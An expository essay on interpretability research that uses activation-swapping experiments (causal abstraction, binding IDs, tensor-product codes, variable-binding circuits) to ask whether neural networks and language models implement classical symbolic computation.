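Researchers can put an artificial network into a chosen state and see what it does next. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to use this to test whether a program explains a network's behaviour. Researchers write down a candidate program, guess which part of the network holds each of its variables, and then swap activity between runs to check the guess.

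Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, with an intermediate variable S for a + b. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. Given 4, 6 and 9, it outputs 19. The researchers now run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activity in the place that should hold S with the activity from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will add 10 to 3. Programs that add the numbers in a different order predict different results:

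| Program | Intermediate value in the second run | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c | 10 | 13 |
| (a + c) + b | 13 | 15 |
| (b + c) + a | 15 | 16 |

If the output stays at 6, the activity in that place made no difference. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with 4, 5 and 6 as the second input, but all three programs predict 12 for those numbers. One swap can therefore prove very little, and the full test requires the program and the network to agree for every pair of inputs.

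The network and the program rarely agree perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that turn out as predicted. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the program is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score means it is an approximate one. The score also has to be compared with chance, because when the answer is yes or no, a swap that does nothing useful can still agree with the program about half the time.

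The general theory is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it is to implement a program. The main condition is

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the program and i is a change to the network's activity. The function τ translates the network's states into the program's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the program. The equation means that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the program. This is Chalmers's requirement in a form that researchers can test.

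### Why decoding a variable is not enough

An older method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a variable from the network's activity. Suppose a network has three hidden units that hold a + b, c and b, and its output unit gives them weights of 1, 1 and 0. A probe can read b perfectly from the third unit. But if researchers change that unit from 2 to 6, the output is still a + b + c, because the third unit's weight is 0. Geiger and colleagues make the same point in their 2021 paper with a network in which a probe finds information that doesn't affect the output.

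In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition, while swapping tests the second and shows what an error would look like. After the swap in the adding network, S is 10 although a and b are 1 and 2, so the total is too high by 7.

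### Finding variables in a mixed code

Chalmers's condition that each part have its own region would rule out many connectionist codes. In Smolensky's mixed grid for "cats chase dogs", all four numbers depend on both animals, so the chaser has no region of its own. Chalmers suspected the condition was too strict, since even an ordinary computer may move a variable around its memory.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how to test a mixed code. Their example network computes whether p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

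| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only q is true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Both are true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| First run, with h₁ from the second | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |

If h₁ held p, the swap would have made p true and the answer would have been "true". But the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20°. If researchers rotate the activity back, swap the first number and then restore the rotation, the network gives the right answer every time. Geiger and colleagues propose distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find such a rotation.

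Rotation makes the test fairer to networks, but also easier to pass. Suppose a network keeps a, b and c in three units and adds them all in one step at the end, so it never computes a + b separately. Researchers can still treat a + b as a direction in the network's activity and swap in a new value. With the same inputs as before, a + b has to rise from 3 to 10, so they add 3.5 to each of the first two units. The units now hold 4.5, 5.5 and 3, and the output is 13, as (a + b) + c predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether experiments like these can identify a single algorithm. In this example they can't, because the same method also confirms the other two programs.

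With a finer swap, researchers can change a without changing b in this network, which would be impossible if the network had already added them and held only the sum. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran this kind of check on a language model that seemed to represent whether one word entailed another, and found that it was only storing the two words together. Swaps can also push a network into states that it never reaches by itself. Here the units held 4.5 and 5.5, which whole-number inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this problem.

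### A mapping that does all the work

A rotation is a linear mapping, which can only form weighted sums of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that Putnam's problem returns without some limit on the mapping, because under fairly mild conditions a perfect mapping exists between any network that solves a task and any program that solves it. The network must be large enough for the program, different inputs must produce different activity in every layer, and every layer must have some activity that leads to each possible answer. The inputs must also be countable, as strings of text are.

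To see roughly why, suppose a network has memorised the totals of all 1,000 combinations of three digits, with an unrelated pattern of activity for each. A sufficiently flexible mapping can label the pattern for 1, 2 and 3 as "S is 3 and c is 3". Changing S to 10 then only requires substituting any pattern that makes the network answer 13. Every swap works this way, even though the network only stores a list of answers. Chalmers warned in 1996 that arbitrary global mappings would destroy the independence of a program's parts.

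Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their program had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the swaps worked 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. Changing the activity picked out by the mapping made the model produce the right name.

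Limiting researchers to linear mappings removes most of this freedom. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings scored close to perfect only after the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But the mappings sometimes did better than the model, so they may have solved part of the task themselves. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. No linear mapping can separate identity from position in these networks.

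Testing the mapping on new items is a better safeguard, since it doesn't depend on guessing the code in advance. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. Geiger and colleagues also put most weight on new cases. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces uses a general procedure for sameness, the child should be able to apply it to arrows pointing up and down. Geiger and colleagues still accept that a network implements any program for which some mapping exists, because the mapping lets someone control the network. But they say that this may explain very little. Classicists claim more than the existence of such a mapping when they say that the mind runs a program.

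### Four things to look for

A swapping test can show that a network computes (a + b) + c without showing that it has symbols. The definition of classical computation suggests four more specific tests. In each, researchers should fit the mapping on some items, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

| Property | Experiment | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
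| Reusable symbols | Take the code for Bill from "Bill loves Ann" and put it in place of Carl in "Ann loves Carl" | The network answers questions as if it had read "Ann loves Bill" | The swap works only with a separately fitted code for Bill in each role |
| Binding that works for new items | Repeat the swap with names that played no part in fitting the mapping | It works about as well as before | It works only for the original names |
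| Operations indifferent to content | Replace the value that an operation is about to act on | The same machinery produces the right result for any value | Different values need different machinery |
| Storage that can be addressed and overwritten | Change one stored value, or the address that a later step will use | Every later step uses the new value or address, and other values stay the same | Other values change, or some later steps keep using the old one |

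The first test has to allow for codes like Smolensky's, in which Bill as lover and Bill as loved are different patterns. Researchers may convert one pattern into the other if a conversion they worked out from other names also works for Bill. If every name needs its own conversion, the network represents names separately in each role and has no shared symbol for Bill.

A classical machine can also fail the third test if it misreads its input. Lake and Baroni's network did far better when a word meant green than when it meant yellow. It might have had a poor operation for repeating yellow, or a good operation that received an inaccurate code for yellow. Researchers could find out which by inserting an accurate code for yellow just before the operation. If the network then got the answer right, the operation would not depend on colour.

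The fourth test shouldn't require an overwritten value to be erased. A transformer that reads y = 5 and later y = 2 keeps both entries, but if changing the old 5 to an 8 never affects its later answers, the 5 has in effect been overwritten. Pointers need a separate check. Suppose the network has also read that w always has the same value as y. Changing the stored reference from y to x should make w take x's value. If the network had copied the 5 instead, there would be no reference to change, and w would still be 5 after y became 2.

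A network could pass some of these tests and fail others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's account depends on the first three, and Gallistel and King's depends most on the fourth.

Scores just below 100% are harder to interpret. Suppose a network follows the program for sameness but treats one pair of different shapes as the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that a program that included this exception would fit the network perfectly, but the simpler program might still explain more, with the exception counted as a mistake. Whether it does depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If they are scattered, the network looks like a classical system with some noise. Smolensky's view that symbolic rules are approximations gains support if the mistakes follow a pattern that only the network's weights and activations can predict, such as confusing things with similar codes.

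### Do symbols describe the problem or the mechanism?

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may belong to Marr's top level, which describes the problem a system solves. Logic and grammar might describe what people and networks compute without describing the steps they take. One reason is that networks now do many things that once seemed to require internal symbols. Another is that they learn to do so from language, computer code and mathematics, all products of symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that placing symbols at the middle level, among the mind's actual representations and procedures, requires new evidence, and they call for a better theory of when one kind of system implements another.

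Goodale and Mascarenhas give the classicist answer that describing the right behaviour doesn't explain why related abilities always occur together. They think only analysing thoughts into parts explains this.

This is a fair objection to stopping at Marr's top level, but it doesn't show that the symbols are physically present. Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that a mind with the four-sentence language might store it as a list. Swapping tests would find no parts in such a mind, and Fodor and Pylyshyn required physical parts. If a network behaved systematically but failed the first three tests under well-controlled mappings, that would be strong evidence for Griffiths and colleagues' view of that network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's account would be false of it.

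## What have experiments found inside trained networks?

Researchers have run tests like these on many trained networks and found reusable parts in some, collections of shortcuts in others, and sometimes both in the same network. In the broadest study, McCoy and colleagues tried to replace the networks' own codes with tensor products.

### Replacing a network's code with a formula

One of their networks reverses lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns Q M Z into a single vector, and its second half, the decoder, turns that vector into Z M Q. McCoy and colleagues approximated the encoder's vector, E, with the formula

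E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a vector for a letter, rᵢ is a vector for its position, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. They adjusted all of these until the formula's vectors were as close as possible to the encoder's. Then they gave the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists, and counted how often it got the whole answer right.

The formula could easily have failed, because it requires the codes for different lists to be related by simple arithmetic, and nothing in the design of an ordinary network requires this. For example, if positions are counted from the left, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z.

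They tested a plain feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a transformer that had to encode the whole list in one vector. They trained ten copies of each on each of three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. The formula worked best when each role recorded a letter's distance from both ends of the list. With these roles, the decoder averaged 97.3% of lists correct in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and over 99% in the other eleven.

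This success isn't due to having more parameters to adjust, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours did worse with 729 roles than the successful scheme did with 21. A scheme that gave every letter the same role also failed, as expected when order matters. That scheme worked well for networks that had learned to sort lists alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

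McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models. They guessed that a model's vector for a full stop would represent the sentence before it, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was still perfect when they replaced the model's vector with the formula's. For more complicated sentences, the formula's vector worked better than the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it raised accuracy from 71% to 96%. They think the model's code is a noisy tensor product and the formula removes the noise. That is plausible, but it means a high score doesn't show how cleanly the model itself represents the structure.

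It also doesn't show that the model uses the structure, because a different network did the reconstruction. To test whether the model does, the researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and replaced its own vectors for the input in all 25 layers. With the best choice of roles, its average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

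### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

In a tensor product, the code for a sentence is the sum of the codes for its parts, so researchers can edit one part. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the code for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the code for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then responds as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

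McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and the edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. In one grammar task, moving an adjective worked 98% of the time, moving a relative clause 96%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89%. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time.

Editing a word's own vector was usually enough to change which word filled a role. Moving a word to another role worked much less well without also editing the vectors of other words. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about structure over several tokens.

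These edits would also be possible if "clever as subject adjective" and "clever as object adjective" had unrelated codes. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they fitted it without any lists that had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If a list contained three left-out pairs whose codes were unrelated to the codes of their parts, the best strategy would be to put the three leftover letters into the three gaps at random, which is right one time in six. The formula beat this kind of guessing for every network except the ordinary transformer that took letters from alternate ends, and GPT-OSS when it did arithmetic.

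Although the pairs were new to the formula, they had appeared in the networks' training. The result therefore shows that the networks' codes are systematic, but not that the networks could handle combinations outside their training. McCoy and colleagues accept that networks often do badly on new combinations, and suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for combinations in their training.

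The method has other limits. The experimenters have to supply the roles, and for GPT-OSS they wrote rules for each task that gave words roles such as "second letter in the list called x". The study therefore describes the finished code but doesn't explain how GPT-OSS works out which role a word has. The method also can't distinguish tensor products from schemes such as Plate's circular convolution, because the matrix W can turn one into the other.

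### Tags that connect names to facts

Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. It has to connect Bob with Thailand to answer that he lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that it does this with tags called binding IDs. The model adds one tag to its vectors for Alice and France and another to those for Bob and Thailand. When someone asks about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches his.

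Addition ignores order, but it is enough here because each word has its own vector. The tag only needs to show which vectors belong together.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 texts. They could then swap the tags without changing the names or the countries. These are the results for LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion parameters:

| Change to the model's activity | Right about the first person | Right about the second |
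|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change the countries' vectors by a random vector of the same size | 98% | 100% |

With the tags swapped, the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the swap had only made its answers random, about half of them would have been right.

The tags were also fairly general. With three people, the model got 88% right using tags estimated from texts like these, and 71% using tags from texts about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 33%. But tags from short biographies gave only 47%, and the model confused people whose tags were too similar. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

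### Do the tags still work with 20 items?

Later researchers concluded that such tags mainly record a pair's place in the list, such as first or second. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on longer lists, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
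- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activity at the end of the second text into the first, just before the model would have fetched its answer. The new answer shows what the activity contained:

| What the copied activity contains | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| The pair's place in the list, which is second | Jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | Ale |
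| A pointer to the answer, pie | Pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tea |

With 20 items in the list, place almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and many of the other answers came from nearby places. The models compensated by also using names and pointers. A formula combining all three matched Gemma's answer probabilities with a score of 0.95 out of 1. Place alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all answers as equally likely.

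The activity that seemed to be a pointer might instead have encoded the word "pie". To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that the answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activity from the second text to the first, but it did when they copied activity from one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer. The earlier activity must therefore have pointed to a word in the text without encoding the word itself.

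Long stretches of irrelevant text made the information about each item's place in the list even vaguer. With about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text, this information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item. Dhayalkar's suggestion about overlapping keys and spread-out attention might explain these failures. An ordinary computer, by contrast, can fetch the tenth record as reliably as the first.

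### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a transformer with 37.8 million parameters learned to look up variables. They gave it short programs containing lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked for the value of z. Finding the value could take up to four steps, and each program also contained irrelevant lines.

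The network learned in three phases. At first it had learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it gave the number on the first or second line. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, it learned to follow the chains and got over 99.9% of new programs right.

To see how, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another number in a copy of the program, then replaced activity in the original run with activity from the altered run, one place at a time. The number travelled from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the question. One attention head, one of the many lookups a transformer does in parallel, helped with both the second and third steps. The network therefore reused some of its machinery instead of having a separate circuit for every step.

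They also found separate parts of the activity for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the part for numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87% of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses its activity as an addressable memory. The variable names work like addresses, since the network uses them to find the right line. But the b in "q = b" comes to hold the number itself, so the network seems to copy values along the chain instead of storing pointers for later use.

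The trained network follows references, but it also kept its early shortcut of looking at the first line. When the answer was there, an early layer usually moved the number straight to the end of the program, without passing it along the chain. Accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because the shortcut gives the right answer in these cases.

### Variables for abstract patterns

In 1999 Gary Marcus and his colleagues used patterns such as ABA and ABB to argue that infants learn abstract rules. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on similar patterns, using arbitrary tokens so that familiar word associations couldn't help. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

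They propose that the model does this in three stages. Suppose the prompt is "cup fox cup, jar sun". In early layers, some attention heads detect that the third word repeats the first, and mark it as an A. In middle layers, other heads use the pattern of the earlier example to predict that the next item will be an A. In later layers, a third group finds the word that A stands for in the current example, "jar".

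The test for the first two stages compares this prompt with "fox cup cup, sun jar", which follows the ABB pattern. The answer to both is "jar". If swapping activity from the second prompt into the first makes the model more likely to answer "sun", that activity must contain something about the pattern and not just the answer, because "sun" isn't the answer to either prompt. Yang and colleagues found such effects in the early and middle layers, and used a different swap to find the third stage. The heads also attended to the words that the theory predicts.

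This is good evidence for variables, but it doesn't show that a network needs all three stages. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on these patterns from scratch. The networks developed the first stage but then applied the rule in a different way.

Li and Webb tested for variables by subtracting the average code for an A and adding the average code for a B, or the reverse. They counted how often this made the network follow the other rule:

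| Training | Followed the other rule |
|---|---|
| Any word can be an A or a B | 98% |
| Each word is always an A or always a B | Nearly 0% |
| Only 100 words, with 2 rules | 5% |
| Only 100 words, with 10 rules | 95% |

The networks in the first two rows did equally well on new problems of the kind they had trained on. Li and Webb then reversed the words' roles. Networks that had learned only 100 words and had always seen each in the same role failed, but networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. In a separate task that required tags like Feng and Steinhardt's, tying words to roles reduced the success rate of swapping tags from 100% to 44%.

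This matters because a symbol should be able to fill any role, even in a combination as unusual as van Gils and colleagues' example of a sulphur-smelling bird. Some of Li and Webb's networks allowed this and others with the same architecture did not. The difference came from their training, as it did for Lake and Baroni's networks. With varied training, even a feedforward network without attention passed the test in all five runs. Ordinary text is only partly varied in this way, since a name can easily be a subject or an object but many other words usually have the same role.

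### Subtraction without borrowing

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found much less classical machinery in four language models doing arithmetic such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only about 200 hidden units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers was enough to get the right answers.

Most of these units follow simple rules of thumb. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Suppose a second unit makes answers ending in 8 more likely, and a third does the same for answers below 165. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it becomes the most likely answer, although no unit has borrowed a 1 from the next column. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important units as following rules of thumb, but their standard was fairly lenient, since a unit had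 to match a rule on only about 60% of the sums they compared.

This fits poorly with a classical procedure that works the same way on every number, since different numbers depend on different units. However, the researchers used only numbers that each model reads as a single token (up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B), so the models had no separate digits to arrange in columns. The models also had to answer immediately, so the experiments don't show how a model calculates when it can write out its working and do one column at a time.

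The results are compatible with McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS, because a model could represent 3 and −4 as separate, replaceable parts of an expression and still multiply them using rules of thumb.

### How close are these networks to classical computation?

| Property | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable symbols | McCoy and colleagues moved words between roles and predicted the codes for most pairs they had left out | Li and Webb found almost no effect of changing roles when training had tied words to them |
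| Binding that works for new items | Feng and Steinhardt moved tags from one kind of text to another | The tags worked poorly between some kinds of text, and similar tags caused confusion |
| Operations indifferent to content | Yang and colleagues found heads that handled patterns of arbitrary words | Nikankin and colleagues found different units for different numbers |
| Storage that can be addressed and overwritten | Gur-Arieh and colleagues found pointers, and Feng and Steinhardt changed one person's country without affecting the other's | Place in the list became an unreliable address in the middle of long lists |

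The strongest evidence is that networks can learn reusable symbols and binding, at least when their training is varied enough. The evidence on operations is more mixed, because the same network can use a general procedure for one problem and a shortcut for the next. On storage, these studies show that networks can find values and follow pointers, but none focused on whether a later statement properly replaces an earlier one.

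Some classicists would set a higher standard. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, say a system must be able to make and break bindings as needed, without changing its codes for the items or the roles. Feng and Steinhardt's tags come close to this, because adding a tag doesn't change the rest of the code for France. But Hummel and Heaton think symbolic thought also requires combining bindings into relations such as "x is larger than y" and matching one system of relations with another, and most of these experiments test simpler abilities.

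McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, think their results support his view that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. The failed edits are weak evidence for this, since the formula may have described GPT-OSS's code slightly inaccurately. The swaps that Gur-Arieh and colleagues made in long lists are better evidence. When the copied activity indicated a place in the middle of the list, some answers matched none of the predictions based on place, name or pointer. These answers tended to come from nearby places, whereas a classical system with some noise might scatter them at random. We would expect this pattern if the network used a vague code for each item's place in the list, but not if it used an exact address for each item.
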